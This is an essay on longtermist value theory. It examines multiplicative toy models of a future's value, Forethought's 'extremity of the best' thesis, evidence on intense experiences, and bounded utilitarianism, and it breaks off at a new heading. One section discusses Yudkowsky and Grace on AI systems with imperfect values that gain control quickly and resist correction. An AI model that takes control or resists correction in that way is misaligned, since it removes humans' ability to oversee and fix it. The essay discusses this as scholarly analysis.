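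**The allocation of space.** Common-sense utopia leaves open who controls everything outside the solar system. The first wave of settlement might decide this permanently, because star systems may be easy to defend. If the first to arrive can claim what they reach, a few determined groups could end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share and there is little scope for trade, much of space will go to people who waste it or use it for harm. From some environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives, any large-scale settlement is a catastrophe and most of the cosmos should remain a nature reserve. For people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock, such a reserve would give up most of the possible value.

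The flaws involving population size and space depend partly on scale, so they reduce value most on views that keep counting extra resources as valuable. The other two could remove most of the value of even a civilisation confined to one solar system. The table lists more possible mistakes from Moorhouse and MacAskill, who expect their list to be far from complete.

| Issue | How a future could lose much of its value |
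|---|---|
| Suffering | People allow some suffering to continue, perhaps for the sake of autonomy, and suffering matters far more than they think |
| Prohibitions | A broadly liberal society bans the most valuable goods as unnatural or disruptive |
| Diversity | The future consists of near-identical lives, each optimised, and variety matters |
| Equality | Some people live short natural lives and others live extraordinarily long enhanced ones, and inequality is bad in itself |
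| Time | People use up resources quickly because they give later years less weight |
| Distant civilisations | People never try, or bungle, "acausal" trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other |
| Simulation | Humanity lives in a simulation, and nobody takes the possibility seriously enough to act on it |
| Infinite value | People reason badly about infinities and miss a chance to create infinite value |
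| Reflection | The first generation able to do so makes its unexamined values permanent |

Some of these mistakes look small but do great harm. Someone who gives each year 2% less weight than the one before would accept a loss in every year from two centuries on, for as long as civilisation lasts, in exchange for an equally large gain this year.

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views, but they don't say which answers are right. Disagreement among views doesn't by itself make any particular future bad, since only the correct view determines a future's value. The list is worrying because a civilisation that chose its answers without regard to the correct view would have many chances to go wrong. This leaves open whether people would notice and correct such flaws.

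### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, so one very low score can make the whole product low. In their example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. If the third score were 1, the product would be 0.71.

The toy model draws each factor independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average of the factors stays around 0.5 however many there are, but each extra factor halves their expected product. With five factors, the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

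To find how many futures are mostly great, take the negative logarithm of each factor, which turns the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the sum of five independent ones follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter 5. The probability that the product V is at least v is then

P(V ≥ v) = 1 − v(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln v

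Before rounding, the 99.9th percentile is 0.477. Half of that is 0.239, which makes L about 1.43 and the bracket about 4.12. Multiplying 0.239 by 4.12 gives about 0.984, the share of futures below 0.239, so roughly 1.6% of futures are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future here, although they define it elsewhere as the 99.99th. The 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

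The model supports neither an easy eutopia nor Dichotomy. Its density at value v is (−ln v)⁴/24, which is highest near zero and falls all the way to 1, so the distribution has one peak and a thin tail. If the 99.9th percentile counts as 1, about 81% of futures are worth less than 0.1, 18% are worth between 0.1 and 0.5, and 1.6% are worth more. Under this model, considering only near-worthless and near-best futures would leave out the middle group, which supplies about 56% of the expected value, while the top group supplies about 16%.

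### Changing the assumptions

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the model as an illustration, and no evidence shows that real futures have five factors or that each factor is equally likely to take any value. The table shows the results under other assumptions. In each row, a future is "mostly great" if its value is at least half of that row's 99.9th percentile.

| How value depends on the factors | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Mostly-great futures |
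|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Product of three | 0.13 | 0.83 | 6% |
| **Product of five (the original model)** | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Product of ten | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Product of five that always share the same value | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Product of five, each between 0.5 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Geometric mean of five | 0.40 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Ordinary average of five | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

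The result depends most on whether the factors multiply or add. If they add, more than two thirds of futures are mostly great, because a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to think the factors multiply. Under total utilitarianism, value is a product, since a vast population contributes almost nothing if it consists of the wrong kind of beings. Goods such as happiness, autonomy and diversity also seem to depend on each other, so a future of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal. They also compare value to personal wealth, which has roughly the skewed distribution that multiplying many factors produces. People who do well on every factor that leads to wealth end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most of them.

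These reasons make it plausible that the factors interact, but multiplying them is an especially severe form of interaction. In the original model, halving all five factors divides the value by 32. If the value is instead the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, halving all five factors only halves it. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any factor does, but using it makes 41% of futures mostly great. So someone can agree that completely lacking any one good would ruin a future and still think that great futures are fairly common.

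Moorhouse and MacAskill's analogy with individual lives raises the same doubt. They note that someone whose life is ideal except for chronic pain or depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the most fortunate. But few people would say that such a life has only 3% of the value of the best lives. If no single flaw can remove more than half of a future's value, as in the row where each factor lies between 0.5 and 1, about one future in seven is mostly great.

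The number of factors depends partly on how you describe them. You could split "how society treats digital beings" into ownership, death and political rights, or merge everything into size and quality, and either choice would change the calculated proportion of mostly-great futures. A long list of possible flaws therefore justifies a large number of factors only if each flaw can destroy most of the value independently of the others.

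The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since the same institutions would probably decide many of the questions. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to think carefully about wellbeing and space too. If all five factors always took the same value, the proportion of mostly-great futures would rise from 1.6% to 13%. The factors could also conflict. Rapid settlement of space, for example, would help to secure a large future but leave less time to agree on a fair allocation.

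None of the versions in the table has two peaks. A second peak could appear if some civilisations had a process reliable enough to get every factor nearly right while the others left the answers to chance. For example, a civilisation that scored 0.98 on all five factors would have a product of 0.90. This reasoning resembles Cotton-Barratt's argument about processes that make good decisions systematically. It implies that Dichotomy depends on how likely such a process is.

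The model also excludes futures worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. Several of the flaws could lead to such futures. Digital beings might suffer in enormous numbers, and on a critical-level view even a vast population of short, happy lives can have negative value. If one factor could be anywhere from −1 to 1 with equal probability, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the expected value would fall to zero. Letting two factors be negative would make the model absurd, because their product would be positive and a future with two disasters would count as good. A better model would subtract the bad things in a future separately. How bad these futures could be affects priorities, because the worse the futures that might follow survival, the less securing survival achieves by itself and the more there is to gain from preventing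 the worst of them.

### The earlier debate about fragile value

The idea that a flaw in one dimension could remove most of a future's value is older than this model. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it inherited human morality reliably and in detail. He claimed that more than one omission would be enough on its own to cause this, but not that every omission would.

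Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. A mind that valued feelings of discovery and love but not their connection to reality might have those feelings forever without discovering or loving anything. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he didn't know whether such a mind was possible.

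He also explained why such a mind would not correct itself. The human desire for novelty is a particular product of evolution, and most possible minds that pursue a goal efficiently would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. He did not object to a strange future, and wrote that he expected beings with incomprehensible pleasures and life stories if things go *right*. Much of his argument rests on earlier essays that this one only refers to.

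Yudkowsky was concerned with futures run by goals that lack some human value. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about flaws in civilisations whose members have all the ordinary human values, including boredom and a concern for reality, but act on a mistaken theory of wellbeing or population. In Yudkowsky's examples, a powerful optimiser puts everything into the goals it has, so whatever is missing from them disappears, whereas factors in the toy model are low by chance.

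The AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that every gap between a description of human values and the values themselves would mean losing everything of value. She objected that the usual examples leave out a value entirely, whereas a system that learned values from data would more likely get them slightly wrong. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face usually still looks like a face. She also thought the argument assumed that an AI would gain control quickly and keep its first values forever. If people could keep correcting it, the outcome would depend on how fast they did so compared with how fast its influence grew, and even imperfect values might lead to a wonderful future.

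Multiplication supports Grace's distinction between small errors and omissions. If each of five factors falls 10% short, the product is still 0.59, while a single factor of 0.03 caps it at 0.03 even if the others are all 1. Fragility means sensitivity to errors, so the claim that value is fragile is incomplete until someone specifies which errors are likely and whether later events would magnify or repair them. Her "wondrous" future might also have only a small share of the value of the best feasible one, so her doubt doesn't show that mostly-great futures are common.

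*On the fragility of values* supports a related limit on Yudkowsky's claim. It argues that if an agent maximises the sum of the right values and some unrelated ones, the resulting world will still be good, provided that the most that could be lost to the unrelated values is trivial by the standard of the right ones. Values are therefore reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and the danger lies in defining them. The online discussion of the essay adds that things can be plentiful without being anyone's goal. The modern world, for instance, produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. This gives some reason to hope for goods that people produce as a by-product of pursuing something else, but little reassurance about goods that compete with other aims for resources.

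### Why utopia can look closer than it is

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the feeling that a rich and free society would nearly be a great future is unreliable. They find it hard to describe any concrete future that is very likely to achieve most of the possible value, and they compare a mostly-great future to the mirage of an oasis that recedes as travellers approach.

The hedonic treadmill is people's tendency to return to their usual level of satisfaction after their lives improve. Someone may think that a certain job or partner would make their life almost perfect. After getting it, they agree that life is much better, but they now see much more that needs to go right. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the same would happen to people who reached a future that looks nearly ideal today. Those people would raise their standards, and if this kept happening, they might conclude that the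 early twenty-first century had been much further from a near-best future than anyone thought.

The argument shows that people's sense of the ideal shifts, but not which of their judgements to trust. People who have grown used to a wonderful world may misjudge it by taking for granted what their ancestors would have valued correctly. If so, their raised standards are the bias, and the earlier impression that utopia was close might have been right.

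Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the comparison is also limited because the treadmill makes people dissatisfied, whereas everyone might be content in a flawed future. Most people today don't find it intuitive that a society would be better merely for having more members, and future people might engineer their own and their children's preferences to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that judgements about whole futures are prone to bias when neither experience nor theory constrains them, and that fragility doesn't rule out every moral view on which a great future is easy to reach. They therefore examine such views systematically, starting with how the attainable value grows with the resources a civilisation uses.

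## Whether the best uses of resources are worth far more than the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views by how the greatest value a civilisation could create grows with its resources, meaning the matter, energy, space and time it controls. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, doubling the resources roughly doubles the value a civilisation could create. At small scales, doubling a society's resources may more than double the wellbeing it can support, or less than double it. But at the scale of many galaxies, the universe looks much the same everywhere, so twice the space offers about twice the opportunity to create value.

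They set aside "superlinear" views, on which value grows faster than resources. Someone who held such a view would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster. Linear views are more plausible, but on those views very few possible futures would be mostly great.

### Using nearly everything nearly perfectly

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. This assumes that a best feasible future reaches the other galaxies and that nobody else would put them to extremely good use. If the chance of settling beyond the Milky Way were less than one in 10,000, the best feasible future would be far smaller, and a single galaxy could account for most of its value.

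Scale isn't enough, because the resources must also go to the right use. Call the moral value that a use creates per unit of resources its efficiency. If a best feasible future uses everything within reach in the best possible way, then any other future's value is roughly

V = s × e

where s is the share of reachable resources that people use, and e is the average efficiency of those uses as a fraction of the highest possible. A mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.5. A civilisation that uses every reachable galaxy needs an average efficiency of 50%, and one that uses 60% of them needs 83%. One that uses fewer than half can't be mostly great at all.

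On a linear view, each large enough region adds its value to the total independently of what happens elsewhere. The best plan is to find the arrangement of matter and energy that creates the most value per unit of resources and repeat it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this arrangement could be a planet with a history spanning an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A universe full of free and happy people would fall far short of the best possible future if some other arrangement created a hundred times as much value from the same resources.

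They think this is probably the case because they expect efficiency to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve and a few cases can account for much of the total. Wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers all follow this pattern. They say the good that different global health programmes do for the same money follows it too.

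The health programmes are the closest comparison, since their value is measured per unit of cost. The other examples, such as city sizes and paper citations, mostly show that fat tails are common. They give little evidence about how much moral value someone could create from a tonne of matter.

### The extremity of the best

In its 2026 paper, Forethought examines a more demanding claim, the "extremity of the best" thesis. It holds that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other *likely* uses. Forethought calls this hypothetical best use "valorium". If hedonism is true, for instance, valorium might be whatever computing material generates the most pleasure per joule.

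The precise version starts from the distribution of efficiency that today's evidence best supports, assuming that humanity doesn't soon die out, and compares two parts of it:

- **Ordinary positive uses.** These have an efficiency above zero but below 90% of the efficiency at the 99.9th percentile.
- **Near-best uses.** These are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in the whole distribution.

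The thesis holds if the average efficiency of the ordinary positive uses is less than a thousandth of the average for the near-best uses. Few ordinary uses can then be of intermediate value, because if more than 1% of them were at least a tenth as good as the near-best ones, they alone would push the average above a thousandth.

Some uses could fall between the two groups, because one cutoff depends on the 99.9th percentile and the other on the maximum. The gap closes if more than one use in a thousand reaches the maximum. Forethought expects some extra probability at the maximum, because some future people will try to create as much good as they can.

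The argument for Dichotomy is then that a future society that devotes its resources to valorium makes the future enormously good, while one that doesn't will almost certainly produce less than a thousandth as much value, which is close to zero on this scale. The argument doesn't depend on a ceiling on value or on societies tending to converge.

Its low peak, however, includes not only extinction but also rich, peaceful and happy civilisations that spread across the universe and use their resources in some ordinary way. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction, and 5% of surviving civilisations devote themselves to valorium. If the other survivors achieve a thousandth of the best value, then 95.5% of the probability lies in the low peak, and the expected value of the future is about 0.046 of the best value. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to about 0.051. Raising the share of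 survivors that pursue valorium from 5% to about 5.6% would raise it by the same amount.

So the thesis could support Maxipok only if nearly every pleasant future counts as an existential catastrophe. It would support putting survival first only if most survivors pursued the best use, and the thesis gives no reason to expect that.

### Possible uses and likely uses

Almost every possible way of arranging matter and energy over time creates no value at all, so the best arrangement is far better than almost all possible ones. Forethought rejects this as an argument for the thesis, because it doesn't follow that the best arrangement is far better than almost all likely ones. Almost every way of arranging matter also fails to produce a working car, but that doesn't mean General Motors probably won't produce one. Carmakers choose arrangements that work, and future people will also choose what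 to do with their resources.

Forethought's earlier essay *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar point about aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

These comparisons show only that the argument is invalid. General Motors makes cars because it is trying to, and whether future people will try to make the best use of resources is a separate question. Someone who builds homes, gardens and concert halls is choosing from a tiny and unusually valuable fraction of the possible uses of resources. Those uses could still be a thousand times less efficient than the best one.

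Moorhouse and MacAskill rely partly on the "astronomical" range of things that future beings could do with their resources, which brings them close to the argument that Forethought rejects. But their claim is about how people are likely to use resources. They ask how often people would reach a mostly-great future if they tried no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. That assumption greatly weakens the car comparison, but the comparison keeps some force because people who pursue happiness or friendship for their own sake will still create value.

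Forethought thinks it is very hard to be confident about the distribution of likely uses by reflection alone, but it accepts three constraints:

- Efficiency can be negative, because people can use resources to cause suffering. This rules out common fat-tailed distributions that allow only positive values, unless someone shifts them.
- Efficiency probably has an upper limit. If value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then the amount of computation that a unit of resources can support limits its value.
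- There is extra probability at both ends, because some people will try to maximise the good and a much smaller number will try to maximise the bad.

The possibility that some people might maximise the bad complicates Dichotomy. The precise thesis leaves out negative uses, so it could be true even if some futures were far worse than extinction. On a linear view, those futures would form a third group with value well below zero.

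### Reports of extreme experiences

There is no direct evidence about future uses of resources, so both works look to human experience, beginning with two famous reports. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. If he meant five seconds, the exchange would make each of them worth more than sixty million ordinary seconds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both statements are probably hyperbole, and doubt that either man would have chosen to die a decade earlier for another such moment.

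Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to quantify such differences. "Valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can experience are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy.

In 2019, researchers paid people $1.75 each to complete a survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They removed 13 of the 110 responses as likely bots or unserious answers, which left 97 people aged 21 to 64. Each person described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and then wrote how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

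Over half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. After Gómez-Emilsson and Percy excluded ambiguous answers, 77 people remained for each question. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain, and the middle half of answers ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain. Some design choices worked against the hypothesis. For example, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy left ratios of 100 or more out of the main analysis, and people gave their slider ratings first, which may have lowered the ratios.

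A hundredfold range of intensity is possible, but the survey didn't measure it. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that roughly six steps would cover that range if each step up from the mildest experience were about as large as the step from second place to first. But the steps probably aren't equal. In a power-law distribution, a common kind of fat-tailed distribution, the ratios shrink further down the ranking. If the best experience is typically twice as intense as the second, the second is typically only about 1.4 times as intense as the third.

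They also ran simulations in which people drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from either a bell curve or a log-normal distribution, which has a fatter tail. The log-normal version matched the survey better in every case. But they tested only these two distributions, and they rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match reflects the shape of the distribution and not the size of the ratios.

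On the sliders, the median rating for pain was 9.6 for the worst experience and 8.0 for the second worst, a ratio of only 1.2. Between 86% and 88% of people described a larger ratio in words than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze a wide range of intense feelings into the top of the scale. People may also exaggerate when asked how many times worse something was. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. About one person in six in the cleaned sample had also rated the second most intense experience above the most intense.

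People who have built pain scales offer some support for a wide range of intensity. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on himself, said that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and that ten of those equal one bullet ant sting. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider the objection that intense feelings use energy, so evolution should have made them only strong enough to prompt action. They reply that many causes of pleasure or pain can occasionally coincide, and a brain that has to register all of them at once needs a much wider range than it normally uses.

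Even if the hypothesis is right, it falls well short of the extremity thesis. It implies a hundredfold gap between the mildest and most intense experiences, whereas the thesis requires a thousandfold gap between the best uses of resources and the *average* ordinary use.

### Weber's law and pleasant feelings

Forethought weighs these reports against research on perception. According to Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus's size. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 would need about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a one-kilogram weight. Gustav Fechner, a founder of the scientific study of perception, concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. If pleasure worked this way, each doubling of its cause would add the same amount of pleasure, and extreme peaks would be very hard to reach.

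Berkovich and Meiran (2023), in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, tested Weber's law on feelings. Volunteers looked at emotional pictures and reported whether each made them feel pleasant or unpleasant. The psychologists then fitted a model to the answers in which the brain gathers evidence until it has enough to decide. Precision fell as pleasantness rose, as the law predicts, but they found no such pattern for unpleasant feelings. In their follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024), pleasant feelings followed the law when the question was about positive feeling, and unpleasant feelings followed it when the question was about negative feeling.

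The first study had 34 student volunteers, 29 of them women, and pictures can induce only a limited range of feeling, as the journalist Hedrih (2023) points out in *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about peaks like Russell's.

Weber's law concerns how well people tell intensities apart. The idea that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity is Fechner's interpretation of it. According to *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, Wilhelm Wundt, another founder of psychology, thought the law described how people judge and compare their sensations. If he was right, people could be bad at comparing two intense joys even though one was far greater.

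Forethought suggests that both kinds of evidence could be right, because pleasure might grow logarithmically within one kind of experience but vary enormously between kinds. Cradling a new baby might give a parent many thousands of times as much pleasure as eating ice cream, yet cradling twins might give less than double the pleasure of cradling one baby.

### Ten excellent years or a small chance of the best

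Forethought also asks which of two options people would choose. The first is ten years of life that are continuously as good as the best experiences you have ever had. The second is a gamble with a 99.9% chance of ten years of zero wellbeing, no better or worse overall than unconsciousness, and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. If the guarantee seems better, you value the best possible experience at less than a thousand times the best you have known.

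Another version removes chance by making the alternative three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of zero wellbeing. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so choosing the guarantee puts a similar limit on the ratio. Forethought finds the guarantee intuitively better in both cases, or at least finds the answer unclear. In its straw polls, people also generally refused a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience, though they may have refused simply because they did not want to die.

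These answers are weaker evidence against the extremity thesis than they seem. The guarantee offers the peak of a human life, whereas the thesis compares the best uses with the average ordinary use. If your best experiences are 50 times as good as your average pleasant one, and the best possible experience is 100 times as good as those, you should take the guarantee even though the best is 5,000 times as good as the average. But a technologically advanced society might make peak human happiness ordinary, and then your best experiences would be roughly the right comparison. Forethought adds that people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience.

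### What human brains can and cannot show

Human experience shows what one kind of brain can do, so it gives a minimum for what matter can achieve, but not a maximum. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and wellbeing mattered only as a means to these. A person can die within minutes and lose all chance of further descendants, but nothing that happens in a few minutes could improve those chances by as much. Forethought thinks this explains why it is much easier to cause people terrible pain than rapturous joy, and suggests that other beings could have joys at least as intense as the worst human pain. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and that nobody knows what larger and more interconnected minds could feel.

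Even if much happier minds are possible, the best uses of resources may not be worth far more than the rest, because ordinary uses may improve too if people learn to design such minds. People's reports of their experiences also don't show how many resources those experiences require. A mind that feels a thousand times as much joy as another but needs a thousand times the resources produces no more joy per unit of resources.

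The evidence so far also assumes hedonism, and other theories of wellbeing make the question harder. A being might want some wonderful life vastly more than the best human life available today. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, the being may gain far more from that wonderful life than people would. Or it may gain as much from it as people would, but much less from a good human life than they do. Nobody has a settled way to tell which is true. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is just as unclear how to decide whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought concludes that we should be agnostic about the extremity thesis.

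### Why the thousandfold thesis is the stronger claim

In 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill thought that fat tails in efficiency were likely. In 2026 MacAskill and Assadi left the extremity thesis open. These positions are compatible, because a distribution can have a fat tail even if the best uses are not a thousand times as good as the ordinary ones.

The table illustrates this with three log-normal distributions. For simplicity, it leaves out negative uses and sets the upper limit of efficiency at the 99.99th percentile. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of efficiency.

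| Spread | How many times the median the top sixth of uses reach | Near-best uses compared with the average ordinary use | Uses at least half as efficient as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 or more | 24 times | 0.11% |
| 2 | 7.4 or more | 260 times | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20 or more | 1,400 times | 0.01% |

Under all three distributions, at most about one use in a thousand is even half as efficient as the best, so on a linear view a mostly-great future is a narrow target. Only the widest distribution satisfies the thousandfold thesis, but the middle one would too if its upper limit were extended to its 99.9999th percentile, because near-best uses would then be about 2,000 times as efficient as the average ordinary use. Evidence that a distribution has a fat tail therefore can't settle the thesis without evidence about its width and upper limit. Uncertainty about the tail doesn't clearly settle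 it either, since the result depends on how to compare value across theories.

How much better the best uses are affects what people should do. If near-best uses are 24 times as good as the average ordinary use, a surviving civilisation that puts all its resources to ordinary uses achieves about 4% of the best possible value. Doubling its efficiency adds another 4 percentage points, as much as raising the chance that it makes the best use of everything by about 4 points. If near-best uses are 1,400 times as good, doubling the efficiency of ordinary uses adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Dichotomy is true only if such improvements are negligible. They might not be, even if the thousandfold thesis is true, because groups that share control of the universe could put some resources to the best use and the rest to ordinary ones.

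## Whether a ceiling on value makes a great future easy to reach

On a linear view, one more galaxy always adds as much value as the one before, so a pleasant civilisation that uses its resources in ordinary ways misses almost all the value it could have had. Many people's moral judgements don't fit this view. Forethought, for example, refuses to gamble Common-sense utopia on a 0.1% chance of something better. One explanation is that value has a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, a civilisation could come close to the best possible future without using most of the universe or finding the best use for it.

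A ceiling also solves the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You receive 2 units of wellbeing if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance halves each time the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds one unit to the expected total, making it infinite. If value grows in proportion to wellbeing, you should give up any finite amount of wellbeing for a single game, even though half of all games yield only 2 units.

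### How a low ceiling produces two peaks

Forethought's example of a view with a ceiling is bounded total utilitarianism:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here o is a possible outcome, and vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of individual i in that outcome, or 0 if that individual never exists in it. The function f rises whenever total wellbeing rises, but it never passes a fixed bound. Forethought mentions the hyperbolic tangent, but a simpler function makes the arithmetic easier:

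f(W) = W / (K + W)

A world's value is W / (W + K), where W is its total wellbeing and K is the amount of wellbeing that takes a world halfway to the ceiling of 1. If K is 1, the St Petersburg game is worth about 0.76, the same as a guarantee of about 3.2 units of wellbeing. Since no prize can be worth more than 1, a 0.001% chance of a prize never adds more than 0.00001 to expected value, however large the prize.

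Now let one unit be the total wellbeing in Common-sense utopia, which then has a value of 0.5. A hundred such utopias around different stars have a value of 0.99. A galaxy with a hundred billion of them falls short of the ceiling by one part in a hundred billion. If its inhabitants used their resources only a thousandth as efficiently, the galaxy would still come within one part in a hundred million of the ceiling, because on a bounded view scale can make up for inefficiency.

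If value has a low ceiling, early extinction is worth about 0 and almost every civilisation that spreads beyond a few stars is worth about 1, so Dichotomy holds. Nearly all surviving civilisations would then do well, which would be a strong reason to put survival first.

### Where the ceiling would have to be

Forethought objects that only a fairly narrow range of ceilings would have this result. If the ceiling is too high, most surviving futures fall far short of it. If it is too low, the world is already close to it and humanity has little left to lose.

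Counting human lives gives a rough idea of the range. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite an estimate of about 10¹¹ for the number of people who have ever lived. Bostrom's lowest figure for the people still to come is 10¹⁶. Suppose all these lives are equally good:

| Happy lives needed to get halfway to the ceiling (K) | Value of history so far | Value if another 10¹⁶ people live |
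|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.99 | Almost 1 |
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |

In the first row, extinction tomorrow would forfeit at most 1% of the possible value. In the last, even a billion more years on Earth would leave 99% of the value out of reach. The middle row meets the requirement, and so do values of K a few times larger or smaller. But someone who sets the ceiling there needs a reason other than the conclusion it supports. If animals' welfare counts, there may be no value of K that meets the requirement. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have died since the dinosaurs disappeared, though they suspect that the average wild animal's lifetime welfare is close to zero and may be negative.

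### A ceiling on the whole universe

The value of history so far matters in this calculation because the ceiling applies to everything that ever happens. This is the most natural kind of ceiling, but it makes today's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. Whether to save a life could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, or on how happy aliens are in a galaxy nobody will ever reach, which Forethought finds absurd.

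It also weakens the ceiling, because a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, and anything humanity adds to the universe's total may cover only a very short piece. Suppose K is 1, and compare a small future that adds 1 unit of wellbeing with a large one that adds 100.

| Wellbeing elsewhere in the universe | Value added by the small future, as a share of the value added by the large one |
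|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0001% |
| Any amount, on a linear view | 1% |

The small future is mostly great if there are no units elsewhere, but if there are a thousand, it achieves about 1% of what humanity could have added, nearly the same as on a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people who apply the ceiling to the whole universe are in practice as hard to satisfy as people who reject ceilings.

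Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other views on which a world's value isn't simply the sum of the values of its lives. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare. If there is a large enough background population that nobody's choice affects, average utilitarianism agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare. They don't specifically consider a ceiling on total wellbeing.

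How much an average utilitarian should sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe depends on the size of the background population, the people whom the choice doesn't affect. In one example, ten billion people now have a welfare of 1, a catastrophe has a probability of 50%, and avoiding it would allow 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2. With no background population, a 2% cut in everyone's present welfare is worth making only if it lowers the risk by at least one percentage point. With 10¹³ background individuals whose welfare averages zero, a reduction of five in a million is enough. With 10²⁰, one in a billion is enough, the same threshold as on a critical-level view with a critical level of zero.

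They have high confidence that the background population is far larger than today's human population, since Earth's past alone is enough to make it so. They are much less sure that it exceeds everyone who could live in humanity's future. The universe is at least 154 times as large as the part people could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, at least 99% of that life should be out of reach. But they describe the existence of other civilisations as entirely speculative.

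If the ceiling applies to total wellbeing, a vast background population straightens the curve only if its wellbeing adds up to a large total, positive or negative. If 10²⁰ animals had lives that averaged exactly zero wellbeing, their total would be zero and the ceiling would work as its defenders hope. So the objection depends on animal lives being clearly good or bad on balance, or on aliens who flourish or suffer.

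Someone could avoid the background by counting only what lies in the future of the person choosing. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who apply the same theory in this way can frustrate each other. In their example, both rank options by the average welfare in their own future:

1. Anna chooses whether to create a person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben makes his choice, or a person with welfare −1, who will live alongside the people Ben creates.
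2. Ben chooses whether to create three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.
3. If Anna creates the first person, Ben sees an otherwise empty future and creates one person with welfare 6. Anna's average is then 3.
4. If Anna creates the miserable person, Ben creates three people to dilute the misery. Anna's average is then 3.5, so this is what she does.

If a person with welfare 0 had been followed by three people with welfare 5, the average would have been 3.75, and both Anna and Ben would rank that outcome higher. Each chose correctly according to the theory, yet someone had a miserable life with no gain to show for it.

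### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

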